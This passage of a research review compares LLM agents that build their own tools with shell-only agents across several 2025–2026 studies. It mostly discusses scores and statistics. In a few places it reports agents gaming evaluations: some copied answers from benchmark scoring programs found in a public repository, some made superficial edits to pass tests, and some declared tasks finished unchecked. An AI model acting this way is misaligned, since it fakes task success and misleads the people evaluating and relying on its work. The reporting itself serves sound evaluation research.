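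Xia and colleagues also mapped the scripts by code similarity. Editors, viewers and search tools formed loose groups, and many of the Open Library tools formed a separate group. The researchers take this variety as a sign that using one set of tools for every task is suboptimal. But a model that writes an editor from scratch hundreds of times will produce many different editors, whether or not the differences are useful.

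### Results on 500 tasks

The main experiment used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and four models, with one attempt at each task.

| Model | Bash only (%) | With self-made tools (%) | Extra tasks solved | Cost per task, bash only | Cost per task, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 16 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 17 | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 24 | $0.56 | $0.68 |
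| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 16 | $0.46 | $0.48 |

Spending more on each task does not explain the improvement here, though it is a common objection and may account for much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro cost almost the same with tools as without. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 21% more, which is far too little to pay for a second attempt.

Chance is harder to rule out. If one treats the two Sonnet scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

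√(0.706 × 0.294 / 500 + 0.754 × 0.246 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The gain of 4.8 points is about 1.7 times that, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The other three gains are each only slightly larger than their standard errors.

The results are more convincing taken together, because all four models improved. The average gain is 3.65 points, about 2.5 times its standard error if the four comparisons are independent. They aren't entirely independent, since they share tasks and prompts.

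A paired comparison, which counts the tasks that only one agent solved, would probably settle the question better because both agents attempted the same tasks. If Sonnet's net gain of 24 came from 42 new successes and 18 new failures, for example, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the gain would be clear. With 110 new successes and 86 new failures, the standard error would still be about 2.8 points and the gain could be luck. Xia and colleagues give only the totals. They also reused published scores for the earlier agents where they could, so some of the difference may come from when and how each agent ran.

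On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent with the same model. The difference is about 16 tasks, which is less than one standard error. The comparison has no bash-only score, so it can't show that the tools helped. It does suggest that tools a model writes during a task can roughly match SWE-agent's human-designed tools, which come with nearly 7,000 lines of code. That assumes the agents had similar limits, but Deng and colleagues describe stopping their agents after 50 turns, whereas Live-SWE-agent could take 250 steps.

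A smaller trial used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in nine programming languages other than Python. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 with bash alone and 23 when it could also build its own tools.

### What the reminder contributed

To separate the effects of the two prompt additions, Xia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 randomly chosen tasks from Verified.

| Set-up | Tasks solved (%) | Tools made per task |
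|---|---|---|
| Bash only | 62 | 0 |
| Instruction to make tools, no reminder | 64 | 2.92 |
| Instruction and a reminder after each step | 76 | 3.28 |

With the instruction alone, the agent made almost three tools per task but solved only one more task (32 instead of 31). Adding the reminder raised the number of tools only slightly, but the agent solved six more tasks. If these results are right, having tools is not enough to explain the improvement.

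Xia and colleagues think the reminder led the model to make tools better suited to the particular bug. But looking back over its work after every step may help a model whether or not it then makes a tool. Xia and colleagues didn't try a reminder that asked the model to reflect without mentioning tools, which would distinguish the two explanations. They also didn't give the agent a good ready-made editor, which would show how much of the benefit comes from just having an editor.

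The sample is also too small to measure the reminder's effect. On 50 tasks, the standard error of the 14-point difference between the first and last rows is about 9 points. On the full benchmark, the same two set-ups differed by 4.8 points. If the 50 results came from the same runs as the full results, the gain on the other 450 tasks was 3.8 points, so the tools happened to help more on the randomly selected tasks than on the rest.

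### When tools make an agent worse

The same 50 tasks produced a striking result with a weaker model.

| Model | Bash only (%) | With self-made tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 44 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 76 |

GPT-5 nano solved 22 tasks with bash alone, but only 7 when it was also given instructions about making tools. The drop is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is better supported than any of the gains. Xia and colleagues read the records of its attempts and found that the model didn't understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. Weaker models had also done badly at making tools in Cai and colleagues' work and at rewriting improvers in STOP.

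Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, and they expect the method to improve as models do. Sheng had made a similar prediction. The results on 50 tasks fit this pattern, but the results on all 500 don't show a steady trend. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score without tools, yet it gained no more from them than GPT-5 mini did. A model may need a certain level of ability to benefit at all, but further ability may not increase the benefit.

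Later evidence makes the prediction look weaker. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Live-SWE-agent with mini-SWE-agent on all of Verified, using two newer models. The tool-making agent scored slightly higher with Claude Opus 4.5, at 78.0% against 76.8%. With Claude Opus 4.6 it scored lower, at 71.2% against 75.6%, solving 22 fewer tasks. The comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival system, and the Opus 4.6 difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. But this evidence of a loss is about as strong as the evidence for Sonnet 4.5's gain.

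They suggest that some agents are sensitive to a change of model because their prompts and code depend on each other. Live-SWE-agent's prompts may also have become a burden, since a model that already edits files reliably with bash loses time if its instructions tell it to write an editor first. Wang, Huang and colleagues didn't check for this, so this is a guess.

### The comparison with self-rewriting agents

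Xia and colleagues also compared their agent with the three self-rewriting systems of 2025 on the 60 Verified tasks that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers had used. Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% with no search beforehand, while the best of the three, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scored 56.7%.

The result means little unless the agents used similar models. The three earlier systems used GPT-5 to edit their code and GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks. Live-SWE-agent probably used GPT-5 mini too, because its score on the 60 tasks is close to the 63.0% it got with that model on the full benchmark and well below the 75.4% it got with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

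Even with the same model, the starting agents were very different. The three systems began with an agent that solved only 40.0% of these tasks, and the bash-only mini-SWE-agent may well have solved many more. Without mini-SWE-agent's score on the 60 tasks, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from self-made tools and how much from a better starting agent. The lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is also only five tasks.

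A fairer comparison is possible on all 500 tasks, where there are scores for three agents using GPT-5 mini:

| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, bash only | 299 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, after 8,000 task attempts | 307 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 315 |

The gaps are eight tasks each, about half the standard error, so these scores can't rank the agents. But they do show that a long search that began with bash ended up close to a short program written by people. Live-SWE-agent did at least as well by adding a few paragraphs to that program's prompt, at a cost of about five cents per task. On this evidence, it is a far cheaper way to reach the same level, though it's unclear whether it can reach a higher one.

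*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-rewriting agent that beat the 65.0% on those 60 tasks, reaching 78.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The models differ, so the higher score doesn't show that self-rewriting is the better method, but it does weaken any claim that building tools during a task has superseded it.

### Saving notes instead of tools

Live-SWE-agent doesn't keep its tools after each task. At about three per task, it would write roughly 1,600 scripts over the 500 tasks of Verified, and about 500 of them would be editors, because it is prompted to write one every time. Each script has to save more work than it took to write, within a single task. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks but leave this to future work, so their results can't show any benefit on later tasks (test 4). They also don't measure whether one tool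 helped to build another (test 3), although they say the agent often revised its tools.

Ren and colleagues call Live-SWE-agent the first software agent to evolve continuously at runtime, but it doesn't meet their requirement that an update outlast the task, because it starts from scratch with each bug. It does improve itself by the looser definition of Zhou and colleagues.

*Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents at fixing security flaws, one that makes tools and one that keeps written lessons. The test used 430 known vulnerabilities from two benchmarks, PATCHEVAL (JavaScript, Python and Go) and SEC-bench (C). The agents worked in rounds, and in each round they retried the flaws they hadn't yet fixed. The new system, EvoRepair, had up to 15 rounds.

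EvoRepair starts as a bash-only agent modelled on mini-SWE-agent. After each attempt to repair a flaw, a model writes a note on the flaw, the approach, what worked or failed, and any general rules. Another model call scores the note for quality and how widely it applies. Before the next attempt, the agent receives the most useful notes from its previous attempts at the same flaw and from similar flaws that became public earlier.

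In one case, a program built a shell command by adding a file name after `pdfinfo`. Someone could put a second command in the file name, and the shell would run it. Without notes, the agent wrote error-prone scripts and then made superficial changes aimed at passing the tests. With a note from a similar case that advised passing arguments as a separate list, it fixed the underlying problem.

All three agents in the table used GPT-5 mini to make the repairs.

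| Agent | PATCHEVAL, of 230 | SEC-bench, of 200 | Total, of 430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash only | 194 | 155 | 349 (81.2%) |
| Live-SWE-agent | 199 | 160 | 359 (83.5%) |
| EvoRepair | 215 | 174 | 389 (90.5%) |

Live-SWE-agent's gain of 2.3 points is close to the 3.2 points that Xia and colleagues found with the same model. The 2.3-point result comes from a different research group and a different kind of task, so it is some evidence that tools help slightly. EvoRepair gained 9.3 points. On PATCHEVAL, the bash-only agent cost $174 in total, Live-SWE-agent cost $186 and EvoRepair cost $194.

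Repeated attempts mattered more than tools or notes. With GPT-5 mini and no notes, the bash-only agent fixed 78 flaws in its first round on PATCHEVAL and reached 194 by trying again, a gain of 116. Tools added 5 fixes and notes added 21. The retries relied on the benchmark's tests to identify which flaws still needed fixing, and an agent working alone might not have such tests.

Hu and colleagues take the result as evidence that evolving experience works better than evolving tools. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because EvoRepair also keeps what it has learned from one flaw to the next, whereas Live-SWE-agent is designed to make new tools for each task. Testing a version of Live-SWE-agent that saved its tools between flaws would help separate the effect of evolving experience from the effect of keeping what was learned. EvoRepair also used a second model, Qwen3-Max, to write and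 score the notes, so GPT-5 mini had help improving itself.

Some of the notes' value came from other tasks. In the successful rounds on PATCHEVAL flaws that only EvoRepair fixed, 82% of the notes the agent received came from other flaws, although Hu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show what made the difference. They also tested the notes, without updating them, on VUL4J, a set of 79 flaws in Java. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent fixed 34 flaws, a relative gain of 9.67%, which works out to three more than without the notes.

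## 2026: are self-made tools better than the shell alone?

Building tools raised Live-SWE-agent's bug-fixing score by 3 to 5 percentage points with models from 2025. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026), Mak, Suresh and colleagues tested newer models on office work and found that an agent with a shell and its own tools did no better than one with only a shell. The researchers, nearly all from Microsoft, mainly wanted to know whether a company should give its agents a shell or a list of approved functions. One of their set-ups also let the agent keep tools it had written, so the study is relevant to self-improvement too.

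### Five set-ups and 654 tasks

The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks set in a simulated software company. The agent uses four services (for code, project tracking, files and chat) and can message 17 colleagues simulated by GPT-5. One task is to check job applicants' CVs in the file store against hiring requirements in the chat. Scoring programs give partial credit for each stage the agent completes. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A language model grades the work against a list of criteria, and the score is the share of criteria met.

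Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task in five set-ups. Several set-ups included typed tools, which are ready-made functions with a fixed name and fixed inputs, such as `gitlab_create_issue`. APEX-Agents came with 20 typed tools, but TheAgentCompany had none, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 for it.

| Set-up | What the agent can use |
|---|---|
| Typed tools | Ready-made functions, called one at a time |
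| Typed tools in programs | The same functions, called from short Python programs with no shell |
| Bash | A shell |
| Bash with typed tools | A shell and the ready-made functions |
| Bash with kept tools | A shell and a folder that carries over from task to task |

In the set-up where the agent kept its tools, it worked through the tasks in sequence. Its prompt encouraged it to turn repeated steps into commands and reuse them, but didn't require this. The model, the task and the basic prompt were the same in every set-up.

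A shell also gives an agent more ways to cheat. During development, some agents found the scoring programs for TheAgentCompany in a public code repository and took the answers from them. Others read the simulated colleagues' files instead of asking the colleagues. Mak and colleagues blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report. Without those fixes, the shell would have had an unfair advantage over typed tools.

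### What kept tools added to the shell

The table gives the average score as a percentage.

| Set-up | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Typed tools in programs | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Bash | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Bash with typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
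| Bash with kept tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

Keeping tools lowered the score slightly in three of the four comparisons and raised it slightly in the other. The agents fully solved 451 of 1,308 tasks with bash alone and 438 with kept tools.

Mak and colleagues also compared the two set-ups task by task, which Xia and colleagues had not done for Live-SWE-agent. On TheAgentCompany, kept tools gave a higher score in 21 cases, a lower one in 29 and the same one in 298. The average difference was −1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.6 to +0.3 (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data). On APEX-Agents, kept tools gave a higher score in 164 cases, a lower one in 158 and the same one in 638. The average difference was −0.2 points, with an interval of −2.4 to +2.0.

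Live-SWE-agent's average gain was 3.65 points, which is above the top of both intervals, so a gain of that size is unlikely for these tasks and prompts. The study's size is therefore not the main problem, but the intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they treat each task as separate evidence. A poor tool written for the fifth task could affect a hundred later ones. Mak and colleagues also appear to have run each model through each benchmark only once with kept tools, and a second run might have produced a better or worse library.

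On TheAgentCompany, about three-quarters of the total loss in score came from cases where the agent used none of its own tools, so bad tools don't seem to be what lowered the score. In those cases, the agent scored 3.7 points lower on average than with bash alone, compared with 0.6 points lower when it used at least one of its tools. The loss may have been due to chance, or the extra instructions may have distracted the agent.

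Nor did the tools save much money.

| Benchmark and model | Tokens per task, bash | Tokens per task, kept tools | Cost per task, bash | Cost per task, kept tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 264,000 | 249,000 | $0.37 | $0.35 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 377,000 | 436,000 | $0.56 | $0.61 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 215,000 | 237,000 | $0.48 | $0.50 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 176,000 | 228,000 | $0.40 | $0.44 |

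Saved tools shortened the median shell command on APEX-Agents from 12 lines to 5, but writing commands accounts for a small part of token use. With bash alone, Opus 4.8 wrote about 10,000 tokens per task and read 205,000, most of which it had already read on earlier turns. Each extra turn sends the whole record to the model again, and the median number of tool calls rose from 7.5 to 9.5 with saved tools. In the APEX-Agents cases where the agent used its own tools, it needed 63,000 more tokens on average than with bash alone. In the other cases, the average hardly changed.

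The tools were ordinary office scripts. For example, `owncloud_dav.py` handled files on the company's file store, and `extract_text.py` extracted text from documents. The agents reused many of the tools in later tasks, so lack of use can't explain the result.

### Why the shell beat ready-made tools

Agents with only bash scored 24.6 points higher than agents with only typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Adding typed tools to bash changed the average score by less than a point. So the typed tools did little harm, and the agents with only those tools scored lower because they had no shell.

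One advantage of a shell is that an agent can combine steps in a single command, such as searching a folder, filtering the results and repeating an action on each one. More than 94% of the bash-only agents' commands combined operations, and on APEX-Agents about two-thirds contained a loop or a condition. With typed tools, each step is a separate call. On TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of those calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% for bash.

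But combining steps can't be the whole explanation. An agent that calls typed tools from Python programs can also use loops and conditions, and it still scored 21.2 points below bash on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points below on APEX-Agents. The shell's broader access is probably a more important advantage. The 60 functions covered the parts of each service that Mak and colleagues expected the tasks to need, whereas a shell can use other parts of those services and other programs on the computer. On TheAgentCompany, the agents with typed tools failed mainly because they left work incomplete or ran into problems with access or the environment. However, only 65.2% of the Python agent's calls succeeded on TheAgentCompany, compared with 92.1% for bash, so some of the gap may come from the models' difficulty with calling tools from programs.

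This makes the result for self-made tools less surprising. In 2024, the tools that Yang and colleagues designed raised GPT-4's score by 7 points, but the 2026 models gained nothing from 60 functions that people wrote specifically for the services in the test. An agent's own tools can add even less, because the agent writes them in the shell and they can do only what the shell already can.

The bash-only agents also wrote their own programs, often a dozen lines at a time. They lacked only the encouragement to turn these programs into reusable tools and a folder to keep them in. The study therefore measures the value of the encouragement and the folder. It can't show how an agent would do without writing any programs.

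### When the maker and the user are the same model

Web agents may have more to gain from tools because they have no terminal and operate a browser by clicking and typing, which is slow and error-prone. A self-made tool for such an agent is a saved function that carries out a series of browser actions. For example, `process_order_to_shipped` opens an order on a shop's administration pages, creates an invoice and then a shipment.

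In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that give web agents tools. Language models wrote the tools in SkillWeaver and WALT, and people wrote the functions that Hybrid-Agent used. They ran five models with and without tools on WebArena, which has working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, and on VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve images.

Tools written by a model mostly helped weaker models. WALT's tools, which GPT-5-mini apparently wrote, raised GPT-5-nano's score on WebArena from 24.4% to 28.6% and Mistral Large's from 35.3% to 40.2%. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-5-mini, and its score fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. Lou and colleagues call this "one-way capability distillation", meaning that a weaker model gains some of a stronger model's ability by using its tools.

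That is useful, but an agent that improves itself has to benefit from tools made by its own model. Lou and colleagues don't analyse that case separately. However, they also varied which model made the tools, using one website for each system. In four of the combinations, the same model made and used the tools.

| System and website | Model that makes and uses the tools | Without tools (%) | With its own tools (%) |
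|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, shop administration | GPT-5 | 43.4 | 44.5 |
| SkillWeaver, shop administration | GPT-5-mini | 25.3 | 29.7 |
| WALT, forum | GPT-5 | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| WALT, forum | GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 33.3 |

With the tools, GPT-5 solved two more tasks on the shop site and one more on the forum. GPT-5-mini solved about eight more on the shop site and about six fewer on the forum, and each change is smaller than its standard error. Across all four rows, the tools added about five successes in nearly 600 attempts.

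WALT's main results provide a larger check, with hundreds of tasks in each of two benchmarks. Using tools it had apparently made itself, GPT-5-mini went from 46.2% to 46.0% on WebArena and from 46.0% to 47.6% on VisualWebArena. Neither change is distinguishable from chance. WALT's developers don't say which model made the tools, so Lou and colleagues inferred from WALT's default settings that it was GPT-5-mini.

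GPT-5-mini's score rose from 25.3% to 31.3% on the shop site and from 38.6% to 43.0% on the forum when it used tools made by GPT-5. GPT-5's score fell from 47.4% to 37.7% when it used WALT tools made by the older GPT-4o. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a tool is limited by how well its maker understands the site.

The tools' design may also have hurt the agents' performance. Many of SkillWeaver's functions were written to complete a whole task, with loops and conditions that worked only if the page was in a particular state. The agents never used a large share of the functions. Lou and colleagues recommend limiting tools to fixed, repeatable operations, such as sorting search results, and leaving decisions to the agent.

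They also had GPT-4.1 turn SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with no help, while GPT-5-nano did better with the functions. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that written notes helped an agent repair security flaws more than self-made tools did. A capable model can ignore the part of an instruction that doesn't fit, but it can't easily skip part of a running function.

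The human-written functions in Hybrid-Agent helped all five models, and GPT-5 rose from 36.5% to 49.9% on WebArena. These functions give the agent direct access to the website's server, which clicking doesn't. But Hybrid-Agent also had the most room for improvement. Even with its tools, it scored below WALT's 52.9% with GPT-5 and no tools, so a better basic agent helped at least as much as a large set of functions.

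### What else helps an agent that has a shell

If self-made tools add little to a shell, other additions might help more. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested several on machine learning tasks. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) It didn't test telling an agent to make tools, but its results suggest how much an agent with a shell can still be improved.

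Most of their tasks came from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent's percentile is the share of human entries it beats, and the best entries earn medals. Each run could last up to 24 hours, and most used GLM 5.2, an openly available model.

The largest improvement came from giving the model a shell and access to files. Without them, the model wrote a complete program as text, and the control code ran it and returned any errors. Brilliantov and colleagues then gave the shell agent repeated sessions and tried four ways of choosing which earlier solution, if any, it should work from. The four methods gave similar results, with no statistically significant differences. Replacing the separate sessions with one long session, in which the agent decided what to try next, raised the share of competitions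 with a medal by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points, to 59.4%.

They made several further changes to this long-session agent. The table gives the effect on its percentile.

| Addition | Change in percentile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to delegate work to sub-agents | −2.9 | −8.7 to +2.9 |
| Three agents working in parallel | +1.3 | −3.2 to +6.1 |
| Three parallel agents that can message each other | −7.6 | −13.9 to −1.0 |
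| Eight skills written by people | −0.8 | −5.2 to +3.9 |
| Four reminders of the time | −5.5 | −10.7 to −0.7 |

None of the additions clearly helped, and two clearly hurt. But the intervals are wide, so a gain of 3 or 4 points from the written skills is possible. The skills test also used only 14 tasks, half the usual time and an agent that already received the time reminders. Brilliantov and colleagues say their evidence supports a "no worse than" claim more strongly than any exact effect size.

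One small tool, which reported the remaining time and how busy the hardware was, did seem to matter. When Brilliantov and colleagues removed it together with some tools for running jobs in the background, the medal rate fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Removing only the background tools did no harm. So a tool can still help a strong agent if it supplies information that the agent needs but tracks poorly.

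The records of the long sessions also show the agent making tools unprompted. It wrote code to load data, prepare it and test predictions, and reused that code in later attempts. This is another sign that a "shell-only" agent may already be building the tools it finds worthwhile.

With GLM 5.2, the plain agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions (on a slightly different set of tasks), while the best of four elaborate systems won them in 47.1%. The result was less clear with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model. The elaborate system MLEvolve had a higher average than the plain agent, but the intervals for their medal rates overlapped.

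### Why the results of 2025 and 2026 differ

Chance probably explains part of the difference. The four gains that Xia and colleagues found looked too consistent to be luck, but Wang, Huang and colleagues later got mixed results with two newer models. The average gain across all six comparisons is 1.9 points, about 1.6 times its standard error, which could be luck or a small real gain. The gap between this average and the 2026 results on office work is about twice its standard error, so luck alone is a possible but not very likely explanation for it.

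Newer models may also need less help. Mak and colleagues note that developers now train leading models to use bash, and Brilliantov and colleagues think such training replaces much of what a scaffold used to provide. Anthropic's models fit this idea fairly well. The gain was 4.8 points with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 with Opus 4.5, and scores fell with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Weak models do badly too. GPT-5 nano got stuck when Xia and colleagues prompted it to make tools. Self-made tools may help only a middle range of models, which can write a good editor but still make mistakes with `sed`.

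The age of the model can't fully explain the results, however. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each gained more than 3 points from self-made tools when fixing bugs but almost nothing on website tasks. The tasks, or how the agents made the tools, must also matter.

Agents fail in different ways on different tasks. Bug-fixing agents edit files constantly, so a self-made editor that warns of failed edits addresses a common problem. Hu and colleagues found that Live-SWE-agent gained 2.3 points on security flaws, which involve the same kind of editing. On APEX-Agents, the usual failures were missed requirements, misapplied rules and wrong figures. On TheAgentCompany, agents with a shell most often failed by declaring a task finished without checking it. A script that extracts text from a PDF does little to prevent any of these failures.

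The effect of prompts is harder to assess. In a small trial, most of Live-SWE-agent's gain seemed to depend on its reminder after every command. Mak and colleagues only encouraged their agents to make tools, so their result resembles that of Live-SWE-agent without the reminder. But Live-SWE-agent's prompts didn't help Opus 4.6, and in the machine learning study, reminders of the time made the agent perform worse. Those reminders had a different purpose, but they show that interrupting a strong model can hurt its performance.

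The agents also made their tools for different purposes. Live-SWE-agent's tools only had to help with the task at hand. Mak and colleagues asked for reusable tools, and SkillWeaver and WALT made theirs before the test began. A general tool has to handle problems that the agent hasn't seen. Mak and colleagues didn't include an agent that was given the same encouragement to make tools but lost them after each task, so they can't separate the effect of making tools from the effect of keeping them.

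An explanation that combines the kind of task with the strength of the model fits the results best. 2025 models gain a few points from making their own tools when they fix bugs, but the gain disappears with newer models or other kinds of work. However, no one has varied task and model separately, and the prompts and the way the agents made their tools changed along with them.

### The best case for each side, and a test

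Live-SWE-agent's gains with several models, on both ordinary bugs and security flaws, are evidence for self-made tools. None of the 2026 studies repeated that method with a new model on office tasks. The shell-only agents in those studies also wrote programs whenever they needed them, so a tie may mean only that strong models no longer need special prompts to make tools, not that the tools don't help.

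The larger and better-controlled comparison supports the sceptics. It used stronger models, matched every task and covered two very different benchmarks, and its results make a gain as large as the one reported in 2025 unlikely. Sceptics can also argue that a model that writes a short program when it needs one is just using a computer, and that this is too little to count as self-improvement. At present, the sceptics have the stronger case on whether agents start from a terminal and improve themselves, at least for office work.

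One experiment could separate the explanations by running an older model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a newer one, such as Opus 4.8, on both the 500 bug-fixing tasks and the 480 APEX-Agents tasks. Each model would attempt the tasks in four setups: with bash alone, with a reminder to reflect that doesn't mention tools, with Live-SWE-agent's prompts and a folder wiped after each task, and with the same prompts and a folder that persists between tasks.

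| Explanation | What the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| Newer models need less help | The older model gains from tools and the newer one doesn't |
| The reminder does the work | A reminder that doesn't mention tools helps just as much |
| General tools are less useful | Tools help when the folder is wiped but not when it persists |
| The kind of task matters | Tools help with bugs but not with office work |
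| The 2025 gains were luck | Tools don't help in any of the conditions |

More than one row could turn out to be true, so the experiment has to vary everything at once. It would also need repeated runs, each starting with an empty folder and the tasks in a new order, so that the result didn't depend on one lucky or unlucky library. If two set-ups get different results on 12% of tasks, a single run of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and four runs could bring that down to about 0.8. A true gain of 3 points would then be easy to detect. Four runs of everything would take about 31,000 attempts. At 60 cents each, roughly what Sonnet 4.5 cost per bug, they would cost about $19,000, less than one search with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

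## 2026: do the tools carry over to later tasks?

The office agents that Mak and colleagues tested could keep their tools from one task to the next, but they scored no better than agents with only a shell. Perhaps the agents seldom needed a tool twice, used their tools often but gained little each time, or had faulty tools. Each problem would need a different fix, and research from 2026 offers some evidence on all three.

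### When a saved tool pays for itself

A tool that takes C tokens to build and saves s tokens per use breaks even after C/s uses. A script that takes 6,000 tokens to build and saves 400 per use breaks even on its 15th use.

That assumes the agent builds only tools it will need again. An agent that builds four such scripts and goes on to use only one has spent 24,000 tokens, so the useful script has to run 60 times to pay for all four. Errors raise the number further. If a tool gives a wrong result in a fraction p of its uses, and each error costs L tokens to find and repair, the saving per use falls to s − pL. If r is the share of tools that the agent goes on using, each of those tools needs this many uses to break even:

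n = C / (r(s − pL))

In the example, let r be a quarter and L be 8,000 tokens. A tool that is wrong in 2% of uses then needs 100 uses to break even. At 5%, the errors use up as many tokens as the tool saves, so it never breaks even. An unnoticed error may do more harm than these figures reflect, because it ends up in the agent's answer.

A library also takes up context when the agent isn't using it. If the prompt lists 50 tools at 40 tokens each, the model reads an extra 2,000 tokens on every turn. But building a tool can take less extra work than it seems, because an agent that has to write code for its current task anyway only has to make that code general and save it.

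### How often agents use a tool again

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee et al., 2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer entirely through bash, so that even a mouse click is a command. The agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long jobs on a Linux desktop. It saved 776 programs across 89 of the tasks and ran 192 of the programs (24.7%) more than once.

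In one task, the agent had to file an expense claim using receipts from an email account and charges from a bank account. It wrote an 18-line script that opens an email by its subject and a 12-line script that searches the bank's transactions, and called the two scripts 13 times in total. If a line of code takes about 12 tokens and a call takes about 30, the scripts and calls used about 750 tokens. Writing similar code from scratch each time would have used about 2,300. On these assumptions, the scripts had saved tokens overall by the third call.

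The saving of about 1,600 tokens is small, since the agent wrote an average of 42,000 tokens per task and processed over 4 million. The scripts may have saved more by removing the need to open each email with the mouse.

Lu and colleagues counted reuse only within a task. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that Live-SWE-agent's tools mainly help with later steps of fixing the same bug. Such counts show that agents find some of their programs worth running again, but not whether those programs would help with later tasks.

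The tools in Mak and colleagues' study did have the chance to help with later tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Tools made | Tools used at all | Tools used on a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 (57%) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 (50%) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 (44%) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |

The agents reused 42 of the 75 tools (56%) in a later task. That is far more reuse than critics found in 2024 in a system for writing proofs, which had reused only a handful of its 20,000 lemmas. The agents relied heavily on a few tools. Across both models, they used `extract_text.py` in 254 of 960 attempts at APEX-Agents tasks and `owncloud_dav.py` in 122 of 348 attempts at TheAgentCompany tasks.

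The tools were used so often that saving a few hundred tokens per use would easily have made up for the tokens used to build them, so each use must have saved very few tokens or even used extra ones. One reason is that the agents already wrote reliable commands. With Opus 4.8, about 95% of calls succeeded whether the agent reused a tool or wrote new code. With GPT-5.5, calls to reused tools succeeded less often than new code (80.1% against 86.2% on APEX-Agents), mostly because the system rejected their arguments more often.

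### An agent in daily use

Someone who uses an agent every day is likely to repeat the same jobs, whereas benchmarks give the agent unrelated ones. An engineer at ngrok, a networking company, built a coding agent named bmo and used it as their main coding assistant for two weeks in early 2026. The engineer's account covers one user and has no control group, but it describes problems that benchmarks tend to miss.

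The agent began with three tools, which ran shell commands, loaded skills and reloaded its tool library. Its prompt included an instruction to stop and build a new tool whenever it ran into difficulty. After every ten sessions, it also reviewed its logs and made improvements. Over nearly 100 sessions it gained 11 tools and seven skills.

However, the agent built or greatly improved only two tools while working on other tasks, and left nearly all the rest for maintenance. The engineer suspects that an instruction at the start of a long prompt has less influence than the user's latest request. This fits the small trial of Live-SWE-agent, in which telling the agent to make tools did little until the control code repeated the suggestion after every command.

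The skills had a similar problem. One told the agent to record the user's corrections and preferences whenever it noticed them, but the agent used it only twice in more than 60 sessions. Another gave the agent three questions to answer at the end of each session, and worked every time. The engineer later blamed part of the first skill's failure on a poor description in the prompt.

One tool clearly helped with a repeated job. In the first week, the agent tried to check that a web server started correctly, but it couldn't shut the server down, and the engineer had to step in. By the second week, it had a tool that started the server, tested it and shut it down. The evidence that specialised tools are more reliable in general is weaker. The engineer gives success rates of 80% to 100% for four of them and 84% for the general shell tool, but in a log excerpt from the same article, the shell tool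 succeeded in 622 of 676 calls, or 92%. Two of the four specialised tools have success rates below 92%.

The engineer also had to notice most of what needed changing. The agent could analyse its past sessions well when that was its only job, but it rarely spotted its own bad habits during other work.

### Skills written by agents and by people

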